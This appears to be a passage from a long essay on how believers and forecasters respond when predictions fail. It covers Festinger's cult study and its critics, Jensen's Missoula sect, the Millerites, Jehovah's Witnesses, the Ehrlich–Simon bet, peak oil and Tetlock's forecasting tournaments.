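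*When Prophecy Fails* classed only eight of the 33 people who attended the East Lansing meetings as heavily committed. But a year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely" in the messages. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that if Kelly is right, the researchers behaved as their own theory predicts, by setting out to convert everyone else after their prediction failed. However, ambition would explain their behaviour just as well.

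### Testing dissonance in the laboratory

Gulyas also thought the flaws in the study did less harm to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly supposes. Psychologists have mostly tested the theory with experiments, most often using *induced compliance*, in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and simply tells the others to write. According to the theory, the students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further towards the essay than those of the other students.

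Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the students were asked to argue for higher tuition fees. The design was based on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations. In the replication, after exclusions, students reminded that they could refuse rated their agreement with the fee increase at 2.60 on average, on a nine-point scale where 9 meant strong agreement. Students who were simply instructed to argue for it averaged 2.66. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The reminder had worked, since the first group rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9 and the second at 4.44.

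Students who argued for the fee increase ended up less opposed to it than students who wrote about something else, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. Dissonance could explain this, or the students may have found some of their own arguments persuasive.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, objected that a rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so the comparison group may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their comparison groups, and the researchers had still counted the results in favour of the theory. *When Replication Fails* also lists around a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people in each condition. Estimates from groups that small are unreliable, and journals are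 more likely to publish the large estimates.

Sleegers and colleagues tested whether a feeling of free choice makes people change their opinions more. It apparently does not, at least in this setting, though they do not claim to have disproved the theory. The students in the experiment had not seen events refute a belief, had no fellow believers, had sacrificed nothing, and spent at most five minutes on the essay. The result weakens one of the main supports for the general theory, but it is poor evidence about how someone who sold a house because of a prediction behaves after the date passes.

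### Two groups in fallout shelters

Hardyck and Braden (1962) looked for Festinger's effect in a Pentecostal group they called the Church of the True Word, whose members had gone underground to escape an expected nuclear attack. Balch and colleagues report that 135 believers entered the shelters and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet, Mrs. Shepard, told them to come out. In interviews afterwards, members said that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. They still thought war was imminent, but they did not try to win converts despite having plenty of opportunities.

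Kelly cites Hardyck and Braden's study as one that found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. Balch and colleagues say it found lasting conviction but no recruiting. They were not entirely convinced that the conviction had lasted, because the study relied on interviews after the event and had no direct observations to check them against. Balch and colleagues point out that members of unpopular religious groups often hide their feelings from outsiders.

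Balch and colleagues directly observed a small sect led by Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, with his permission. The sect had broken away from the Baha'i Faith, which disowns it. Jensen predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. He had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Many had gone into debt to build them, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions and had recruited energetically for years.

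The observers joined believers in three shelters. In the largest one in town, people went on with last-minute jobs as 5:55 approached, then fell quiet. At about half past eight a large group, including Balch, went out to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. By midnight about two thirds of the people in the shelter that afternoon had left. Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, and later admitted he had been "grasping at straws". Members most often explained the failed prediction by saying that Noah, too, had been wrong about the flood the first time.

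On 16 May Jensen brought a box of books to a gathering of 36 core members and urged them to distribute copies all over town, but nobody took any. Hardly anyone recruited that summer. Attendance at the group's feasts fell from about 80 on the eve of the war to 11 in late September, though the 80 had included friends and relatives who had never really believed.

Yet six months after the date, only four believers in Missoula had left the faith. The others talked less about Jensen and more about living by Baha'i principles. They still expected a war, but their own estimates of when it would come now ranged from within a year to the turn of the century. Most had in effect revised the forecast. Some who had seemed to be true believers in April now insisted that they had always had doubts.

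### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Jensen's group kept setting dates. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues followed it until 1996 and counted twenty that failed (*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, 1997). Jensen set the first two, for the war and for a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. Neal Chase, a follower who took over much of the scriptural interpretation, set the other eighteen in the 1990s, most of them for the nuclear destruction of New York.

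The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they issued press releases and urged members to recruit. They had seven kinds of explanation to choose from, including a miscalculation, a reprieve from God, a test of faith and a spiritual fulfilment. When the earthquakes predicted for 1991 did not come, Jensen said that a leading member's defection had been a "spiritual earthquake". Chase had expected a nuclear bomb in New York in November 1992. Three months later terrorists detonated a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase cited a verse in Daniel about "a season and a time", interpreted a season as three months and declared the prediction correct. In October 1994 Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

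Chase's press releases were dated and public, so the sect had a sort of forecast record. But Chase scored the forecasts and decided afterward what counted as a hit.

Ordinary members, by contrast, made hardly any preparations for the comet. They hedged beforehand, saying that it might be a distraction from some other danger or another test, and that Jensen was "only a man". The morning after it was due, they went to work. In the 1990s some did not bother to explain the failures at all. "I think we're immune to it now," said the former vice president of the sect's governing council. Growing numbers of members left, but over doctrine and the council's intrusion into their private lives rather than the failed dates.

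From 1993, Jensen and Chase also hedged their predictions beforehand. Such a disclaimer gives no observation that would count against the prophecy, though it can sound like a sensible admission of uncertainty. Chase told people not to mind whether the bombing came that day or the next year, since it would happen as prophesied. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much weight on the predictions. He said he would leave if nuclear war had not come by 2000, and he is the only member they report as having set a test in advance.

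Most of the group had stopped acting on the forecasts without making the leaders withdraw them. Quietly discounting a leader's predictions protects followers, but it also lets the leader keep making them.

### Who left and who stayed

In 1983, Balch and colleagues compared the three groups to work out why Jensen's group had taken the failure so badly. They had to rely on the 1956 book for Martin's group, so the table below includes Kelly's correction.

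| | Martin's group, 1954 | Church of the True Word | Jensen's sect, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where members were | Mostly in one house | In several shelters linked by intercom | In four states, many at home |
| Leader's explanation | Within hours, after Riecken's intervention | Could reach every shelter quickly | Changed over months and spread by word of mouth |
| Ridicule from outside | Heavy | Little | Little |
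| Facing the press | Together, the next day | Together, on coming out | Only Jensen did |
| Aftermath | A few days of publicity, then collapse | Members professed firm belief but did not recruit | Low morale and almost no recruiting, though most Missoula members stayed |

Members who were isolated on the predicted night seem to have been more likely to leave. In Martin's group, those who had waited alone were the most likely to go. In Jensen's, everyone in Arkansas left and so did most believers in Colorado and Wyoming, while almost everyone in Missoula stayed. But the Colorado and Arkansas branches were only about two years old, so their members may already have been less attached to the faith. Balch and colleagues also had only eight interviews from outside Montana.

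They also gave much weight to the leader's first explanation. Martin's followers had an official account within hours, while Jensen's had to piece one together from rumour and grew quarrelsome and discouraged. Kelly's study has since weakened Martin's case as support for this view. Her explanation came quickly, but only with a psychologist's encouragement, and her group still fell apart within weeks, so a prompt explanation may only postpone doubts.

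The evidence is mixed on whether sacrifice strengthens belief. As Discover noted, Festinger and his colleagues emphasized that members who had sold their possessions or lost their jobs stayed more faithful. But people who make these sacrifices probably believe more strongly in the first place, and even the most committed do not seem to have kept believing the prophecy for long. In Missoula, three of the four who left had been central figures in the group. The later dates required almost no sacrifice from members and caused little disappointment or reflection.

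Ridicule might explain why only Martin's group sought publicity. Hardyck and Braden suggested that people mocked by outsiders feel more need to justify themselves by recruiting. Balch and colleagues added that believers who face reporters together tend to act convinced, whatever they privately think. The students whose views shifted towards the essays they had written may show a milder form of the same effect. But only one of the three groups was heavily ridiculed, and it differed from the other two in several other ways.

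Balch and colleagues think it also mattered what members had besides the prediction. Martin's followers had joined for her messages and had no other reason to stay together. Jensen's followers had close friends in the sect and teachings more than a century old, so they could give up a date without giving up their place in the community. Giving members other reasons to belong would probably help them speak frankly about a forecast.

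These comparisons cannot establish causes, because three groups are too few to separate four or five possible ones. Even the observers who worked openly were not quite outsiders, since Balch's team helped to collate Jensen's last manuscript and prepare the shelters. After the date, members who had been friendly avoided eye contact with the team. Some took months to admit how badly the failed prediction had shaken them, so a researcher who left in early May might have reported that they took it calmly.

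## What became of movements whose predictions failed

In January 2021 many followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, expected Donald Trump to remain president and arrest his enemies. After Joe Biden took office, some of them settled on 4 March, the official inauguration day until 1933. Two days before that date, Snopes' *Can QAnon Survive Another ‘Great Disappointment’ on March 4?* (2021) said that apocalyptic movements rarely dissolve when their prophecies fail, and that failure has even strengthened some of them. Its author, a philosopher of religion, gave the Millerites of the 1840s as an example.

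Since the 1980s, many scholars of religion have held that movements usually survive failed predictions. They base this view on historical records, which cover far more groups than anyone has observed in person. But groups that last leave more records than groups that don't, and critics now argue that this has misled the scholars.

### The case that most groups survive

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that Festinger and his colleagues had misunderstood what holds a religious group together. They thought such groups typically formed around a prediction, so its failure should end the group. Melton replied that a shared theology, rituals and friendships also hold members together. Jensen's sect in Missoula fits this description well.

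Melton took a list of three responses to failed prophecy from the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt. A group can admit it got the date wrong and choose another date or a vaguer period. It can blame someone, inside or outside the group, for interfering with the timetable. Or it can claim the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton thought groups nearly always end up making this last claim, usually by *spiritualisation*, which means deciding that the event did happen, but in a realm nobody can see.

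The Universal Link, an international network of mediums, expected a visible event involving atomic energy by Christmas morning 1967. A year later one of its members, Nellie Cain, wrote that a great outpouring of cosmic energy was under way and that people were struggling to adjust to the new frequencies. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814, at 64, that she would give birth to a divine child called Shiloh. Her symptoms of pregnancy disappeared, and she died within weeks. George Turner, who took up her cause, said that God had taken Shiloh from the womb into heaven, and most of her followers stayed.

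Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost all credibility when the child did not come. Influence passed to John Wroe, who taught that Shiloh would return after a testing period of unknown length. If Turner wanted to keep followers, his mistake was making a second prediction that could fail. When leaders compete for followers, those whose claims nobody can check have an advantage, even if none of them intends to be evasive.

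Melton's other process, *reaffirmation*, is social. Members gather, pray, sing and encourage one another before they have worked out what went wrong. When the Church of the True Word came out of its fallout shelters, Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and the members answered together that they had. They had gone into the shelters believing that the prophecies predicted an imminent attack. When they later reread the recorded prophecies, they concluded, perhaps fairly, that none had predicted one.

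In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson grouped the responses in much the same way. Some groups recruit, some reaffirm their ties, and most rationalise the failure by spiritualising the event, calling it a test of faith, or blaming human error or someone else's interference. Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group, because so many of its members were researchers, but concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Dein (2001), in *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails*, reached a similar conclusion about the Lubavitch Hasidim, a Jewish movement in which many believed that their leader, Menachem Schneerson, was the Messiah. After Schneerson died in 1994, they spiritualised the belief and continued the missionary work that had been central to the movement for decades. This supports Melton's point that groups seldom depend on a prediction alone.

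### The groups that left no records

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the whole literature on failed predictions suffers from *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose that 100 groups make predictions that fail, and 20 of them survive for decades. If historians write about 10 of the survivors but only 4 of the 80 groups that collapsed, even a careful reviewer of the published cases will find a survival rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

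Nobody knows the real proportions, so this example shows only how large the error could be. Kelly's check of the individual cases is stronger evidence because it does not depend on guessing what is missing. Of the five groups that Melton cited as survivors, Kelly found that two had disintegrated immediately and one had lost a large share of its members, while the fate of another could not be verified. Dawson had listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although it was already defunct according to the source for that case. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor too. Kelly concludes that even among the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ends.

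"Fatal" may still be too strong, because it implies that the failed prediction caused the collapse. Kelly cites the historian Greg Eghigian, who observed that local flying saucer clubs of the 1950s often lasted only a few months and that quarrels over personalities and rank made them less stable. Martin's group might well have broken up by the summer of 1955 without any prophecy. Measuring the effect of failure would require comparing groups whose predictions failed with similar groups that predicted nothing, and groups of the second kind would be at least as hard to find in the archives.

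Scholars also disagree because "survival" can refer to a group's name, doctrine, friendships or membership, and any of these can outlast the others. Jensen's sect kept nearly all its believers in Missoula while attendance at its feasts collapsed, so a historian could reasonably say either that it survived or that it did not.

Kelly also argues that groups fare better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they relied on a leader's visions or claims to divinity. This is perhaps because members can blame a failed calculation from scripture on whoever did it and keep the scripture. Martin's followers had only her word for the messages. The two best-documented survivors, the Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses, both calculated their dates from the Bible.

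### The Millerites after 1844

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel that mentions 2,300 days. He took the days to be years and counted from 457 BC, which seemed to give 1843. But the calendar has no year zero, so the count ends in 1844. Correcting this error was a genuine revision, because outsiders could check it without sharing the belief. After earlier dates had passed, the movement settled on 22 October 1844. Melton puts the number of believers at about 50,000.

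The prediction that Christ would return on a particular day was clear, and by the next morning anyone could see that it was wrong. Miller eventually wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Melton describes this as an extreme minority position. Miller still thought, however, that Christ's return was near. Many other Adventists also came to expect Christ to return soon, at a time that nobody could know. Some of them first tried new dates, including one in 1854, but each new date drew fewer believers than the one before.

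Hiram Edson kept the predicted date but changed the event he believed it marked. He had waited through the night with fellow believers in a barn at Port Gibson, New York. At dawn some went home in despair. Edson prayed with the rest, and they set out to comfort other Adventists nearby. On the way he came to believe that Christ had never been due to leave the heavenly sanctuary on 22 October, but had entered its inner room that day to begin a new task. The followers of this idea became the Seventh-day Adventists.

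Edson's explanation made the date impossible to disprove, because nobody could observe what happened in the heavenly sanctuary. Seventh-day Adventists now considered the 1844 prophecy fulfilled, so they had less reason to set another date for it, and their church did not go on to announce a series of dates that failed.

Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton objected that there are several million Millerites today. But the membership figures do not support the idea that most Millerites carried on under a new interpretation. The Seventh-day Adventist Church organised in 1863 with about 3,500 members, 7% of Melton's figure of 50,000 Millerites. It now has more than 20 million, nearly all from families that had no connection to Miller. Other Adventists continued in smaller churches that had dropped the 1844 date. The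 Seventh-day Adventist Church grew because a small remnant recruited well for a century and a half, offering schools, hospitals and a full religious life. Its later success is little evidence of what a typical believer did in 1845.

### Jehovah's Witnesses after 1914, 1925 and 1975

Charles Taze Russell founded the Bible Students, who became Jehovah's Witnesses in 1931. From 1876 he taught that a period called the Gentile Times would end in 1914. Early in 1914 he described his expectation, "true or false", that God would visibly judge the wicked and break up many institutions. Many Bible Students also expected to go to heaven.

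The First World War began in the summer of 1914, but the Bible Students, later known as Jehovah's Witnesses, were not taken to heaven as they had expected. Watchtower's *Testing and Sifting From Within*, from the organisation's own history, quotes a 1916 admission that the belief about going to heaven had been merely inferred and was evidently an error. The same article said that the dates had proved quite right. Witnesses later came to teach that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914. The war roughly matched one of several expectations, which is weak evidence for the chronology, though believers could hardly have ignored it. One of them, C. J. Woodworth, told a member who had left that it was a poor time for ridicule, with ten great nations in their death agonies.

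Joseph Rutherford, Russell's successor, pointed to 1925 as the year when Abraham, David and other biblical figures would return to life on earth. They did not, and this time nobody could easily claim that they had returned invisibly. According to *Look! I Am With You All the Days* (2013), a post on a site critical of the organisation, attendance at the annual commemoration of Christ's death fell by about 80%, from 90,434 in 1925 to 17,380 in 1928. The two counts may not cover the same countries, so the real fall could have been smaller. The organisation has acknowledged a dramatic drop in attendance in some French and Swiss congregations. The Watchtower's *1925—One Hundred Years Ago* (2025) covered the episode under the heading "Expectation Postponed", described some members as understandably disappointed and gave no attendance figures.

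The 1975 date came from a correction. Russell had believed that 6,000 years of human history ended in 1873. Between 1935 and 1944 the organisation found that it had relied on a poor translation of a verse in Acts, which had thrown off the count by more than a century. The new chronology put Adam's creation in 4026 BC and the end of the 6,000 years in 1975. Unlike Mhlakela, who discovered a calendar error just after a date had failed, the Witnesses made this correction three decades before the new date. But they corrected only the arithmetic and did not reconsider whether the seventh thousand years would bring Christ's reign, an assumption that would be tested in 1975.

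A book published in 1966 introduced the 1975 date. According to Watchtower Documents' *1975 New Info*, a critical collection of the organisation's statements, some writers treated the date as definite. Others were more cautious. The organisation's history describes 1975 as "sometimes stated as a possibility, sometimes more firmly". Because the statements varied, readers could take either view, and the organisation could do the same afterwards.

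JWfacts, another critical site, lists the average number of *publishers*, the Witnesses' word for members who report preaching activity:

| Service year | Average publishers | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,656,673 | +4% |
| 1974 | 1,880,713 | +14% |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | +10% |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | +4% |
| 1977 | 2,117,194 | −1% |
| 1978 | 2,086,698 | −1% |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | under +1% |
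| 1980 | 2,175,403 | +4% |

The number of Jehovah's Witnesses who preach grew by 49% between 1970 and 1975 but by only 5% in the next five years. It fell by about 52,000, or 2.4%, from 1976 to 1978, which is consistent with the organisation's claim that the number of defectors was relatively small. However, the totals include new recruits, so more people must have stopped preaching than the net loss suggests. *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult, Says Defector*, an openly hostile article in Christianity Today, reported that baptisms fell by a third in 1976.

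The same pattern appears among Dutch Witnesses. *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (Singelenberg, 1989) found that the 1975 prediction significantly increased their missionary activity, and that recruiting suffered after the date passed. Zygmunt reached a similar conclusion in 1970 about the organisation's earlier dates. Festinger's theory predicts the reverse. An approaching date seems to have motivated members to preach more than the need to explain its failure did. Christianity Today observed that the organisation chose 1975 when growth was especially slow, and that baptisms rose after each announcement of doom. This does not prove that anyone chose the date to increase growth, but a group that grows whenever it announces a deadline has an incentive to announce more of them.

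In March 1980 the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation admitted fault in *The Watchtower*, expressing regret for statements implying that the fulfilment of hopes for Armageddon in 1975 was "more of a probability than a mere possibility". The correction was fairly precise, because it identified overconfidence as the mistake, but it came more than four years late and only the leadership could make it. Members could see that Armageddon had not come, but the organisation expelled some who then challenged the faith of others, and its history compares the departures to chaff blowing away from wheat. People who see departures that way will learn little from the members who leave.

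The Witnesses have not set a date for Armageddon since 1975. They continued to teach that the "generation" of people who had witnessed the events of 1914 would live to see the end, but gave up that reading in 1995, when someone who had been ten in 1914 would have been 91. In 2010 they adopted a new reading, in which the generation includes younger believers whose lives overlapped with those of the older ones. Mikkelsen's *When Prophecy Adapts* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a religion which keeps expecting an imminent end will eventually have to revise the expectation to survive. The Witnesses have revised theirs repeatedly, and each new version has been harder to refute. Watchtower's *2025 Grand Totals* (2025) gave an average of 9,047,083 publishers, more than four times the number in 1975.

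### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

Secular forecasters of catastrophe claim to rely on evidence, so they ought to find it easier to accept a failed prediction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful and offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall.

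In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted Simon's bet. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the real prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had fallen to about 42% of their original price in real terms.

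The bet was public, had a fixed date, and depended on metal prices rather than on either man's opinion. The result changed few minds, least of all Ehrlich's. He compared Simon to someone who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon declined, objecting that the trends did not measure human welfare directly.

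Ehrlich had some reason to keep his forecast after losing the bet. Metal prices were a rough proxy for scarcity and a poor one for famine, and how they change over a decade also depends on recessions and on when the bet begins. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski worked out who would have won in every ten-year period since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The result of a single decade therefore should not have changed anyone's forecast much. But Ehrlich had accepted the test, and the two men had agreed only on who would pay. Neither had written down how much the result would change his forecast, so the loser could pay and keep the same forecast.

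### Peak oil

The forecast that world oil production would soon peak and then decline had a longer life and many more adherents. It began with a success. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that oil production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970. Hubbert's method assumes that cumulative production *Q* follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

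Here *U* is the total amount of oil that people will ever extract and *r* is the initial growth rate. Production peaks when half of the total is gone, so the number of years until the peak is

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{U}{Q} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the world has used 1,000 billion barrels and *r* is 5% a year. The peak is now if the total, *U*, is 2,000 billion barrels, but almost 14 years away if it is 3,000 billion. The date depends heavily on *U*, and economists such as Morris Adelman objected that *U* is not fixed, because higher prices and better technology increase the amount worth extracting.

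In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast in *Scientific American* that conventional oil production would begin to decline within about ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, half-jokingly gave Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the world peak. As oil prices climbed to $147 a barrel in July 2008, thousands of people used websites, chiefly The Oil Drum, to discuss production data and what would follow the peak. Many expected the economy to collapse, and some expected most of industrial civilisation to collapse too.

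The historian Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed more than 1,500 "peakists" for the book *Peak Oil* (2015). Most leaned to the political left, but they tended to prepare on their own, much as survivalists do, rather than organise politically, because they doubted that governments would act in time. Some learned to grow food or changed where they lived. Like the believers who built fallout shelters, they had arranged parts of their lives around the forecast, though a vegetable garden is easier to live with than a shelter if the forecast fails.

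Then American companies learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale. By 2018 the United States was producing more crude oil than in 1970, and world production was well above its 2005 level. Anyone could see this in official statistics, so no leader could decide whether the forecast had failed. But a peak is visible only in hindsight, since production can dip for a few years and recover, so a peakist in 2009 could honestly say that the peak had already happened.

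The forecasters also had a better defence than Edson did. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimated that conventional crude production had peaked in 2006. Campbell and Laherrère had limited their forecast to conventional oil from the start, so they did not invent the distinction to rescue the forecast, and it may have been about right. But shale and other sources filled the gap, and the collapse that had frightened people did not come. Few peakists had given the collapse a date or a probability, which made it easy to go on expecting it.

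The Oil Drum announced in July 2013 that it would stop publishing and become an archive, citing a shortage of new articles and contributors. Commentators took the closure as proof that peak oil theory had failed, but the editors did not retract the theory. Some contributors moved to their own blogs, including Peak Oil Barrel, which continued to follow production figures and forecast the peak. Others seem to have turned to other concerns, as many of Jensen's followers did, without saying what had changed their minds.

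The peakists had one advantage over the Watch Tower in revising forecasts. They had no organisation that could redefine the peak for everyone or expel doubters, and people could leave easily. But nobody was responsible for making corrections either. The archive's eight years of dated articles, some of which compared published forecasts with actual production, are a better forecast record than any of the religious groups left. Readers can still use it to work out which forecasters were wrong about shale, and by how much, but they will have to do most of the scoring themselves.

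## Experiments on what makes forecasters change their minds

Paul Ehrlich paid Julian Simon after losing their bet, but he did not change his forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts for two decades and found that many did the same. He and his colleagues later ran experiments to test whether training, teamwork or having to justify a forecast made people better at revising it.

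### What experts said after a miss

From the 1980s, Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics to forecast events in their fields, and published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that for each question the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years, long enough to see how the forecasts turned out. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90% confident would happen did so about 70% of the time.

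Tetlock also asked some experts, before an outcome was known, how likely it would be if their own view of the situation were right and how likely if a rival view were right. By Bayes' rule, their own answers implied how much they should change their minds after each outcome. Experts whose forecasts failed generally changed their minds much less than that. Tetlock's book lists the defences they offered, which CXO Advisory summarises as bad timing, close calls and bad luck. Tetlock also recorded the defence that the forecast had been the right mistake to make.

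- *Almost right.* Someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.
- *Just off on timing.* Someone who had forecast the breakup of a country that was still whole could say that it would break up later.
- *The right mistake to make.* Someone who had overrated the Soviet threat could say that underrating it would have been far more dangerous.

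Leland Jensen and Neal Chase used much the same defences for their failed prophecies. After a wrong forecast, experts who relied heavily on these defences tended to keep their confidence, while those who relied on them little tended to lower it.

Any of these defences can be true. A referendum lost by one point is weaker evidence against a forecast of secession than one lost by thirty. But a fair-minded expert would apply the same reasoning to successes, and lose a little confidence after a forecast that only just came true. Tetlock found that experts accepted stories of near misses when these protected their forecasts and resisted them when they threatened their theories. When he asked about turning points in history, the most common way to resist was to grant that the event could have gone differently but insist that other forces would soon have led to much the same outcome. Someone who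 thinks a great European war was inevitable, for example, might agree that Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived in 1914 but reply that another crisis would have started the war.

The "right mistake" defence confuses a forecast with a decision. If overlooking a threat would do great harm, that justifies precautions even when the threat is unlikely, as with the villages below the unstable slope, but it does not justify a higher forecast.

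### Training, teams and the best forecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could change their forecasts until the question closed.

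*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, when it randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others joined online teams where they could share news and criticise one another's reasoning.

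The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions open at least a month. Scores in the tournament were the sum of the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. Lower scores are better.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
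| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. By the last week, training made no difference to teams. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* put the overall advantage of teams at about 10%. A 45-minute course takes little time for an effect that lasts eight months or more, even a modest one.

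In the first year, teams did better than people who could see other forecasters' probabilities but not talk to them, and those people did better than people working alone. The teams' success is a little surprising, since in groups like Jensen's fellow believers helped one another explain failures away. But the project told its teams to aim for accuracy, taught them how to criticise constructively and published their scores. Unlike those believers, the team members had not come together because they already agreed about the answer.

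For the second year the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of grouping them to a "steroid injection". The evidence for this effect is weaker than for training or teamwork, because the project left none of the 60 working alone for comparison. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for ordinary teams, and some of their advantage must come from talent and effort they would have brought to any group. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, which suggests that luck explains little of their advantage, since people who had just been lucky would have slipped back towards the average.

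Mellers and colleagues also found that when volunteers gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasts of 100% in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time. The researchers blamed a lack of updating.

### Small steps and large ones

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their probabilities on 481 questions over four years. It measured how often each person changed a forecast, how large the average change was, and how often the person entered the same number again. For example, a forecaster might give Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power in Syria by a certain date, enter 25% again, then move to 45% and later to 9%. The two changes average 28 percentage points, and the repeated 25% counts as one confirmation.

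They then tested whether a person's habits on half of the questions predicted accuracy on the other half. Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.292. Those who made large, infrequent changes scored 0.432, and people with only one of the two habits fell in between. The typical change was 20 points in the whole group and 11 points among superforecasters once they were in their teams. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

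Small changes and frequent changes seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved as the question went on. They clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness.

This result does not mean that a group should revise gently. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's forecasts with every change made smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes raised the error of the last forecast by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20–30% lowered it by about 0.3%, so on average people had moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin found that tournament volunteers moved their forecasts too much, and Atanasov and colleagues found the same by the same method. The findings are compatible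 because a person can waver more than the news warrants and still end up too far from the answer.

Some evidence suggests that training causes forecasters to make smaller revisions. Trained forecasters revised their forecasts by about 12% less than untrained ones, though nobody had told them to, and the smaller revisions statistically accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy. This is probably because the training led people to start from how often similar events had happened, which gave them better first forecasts and made each news story less surprising.

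Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where single events decide the outcome, as in sport or drug trials. Hurricane Imelda was such a case. A forecaster who shifted its predicted track by only a few miles every six hours would have been wrong for much longer.

### Justifying a view before and after stating it

People who expect catastrophe often have to defend their forecasts to friends, reporters or officials. Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better.

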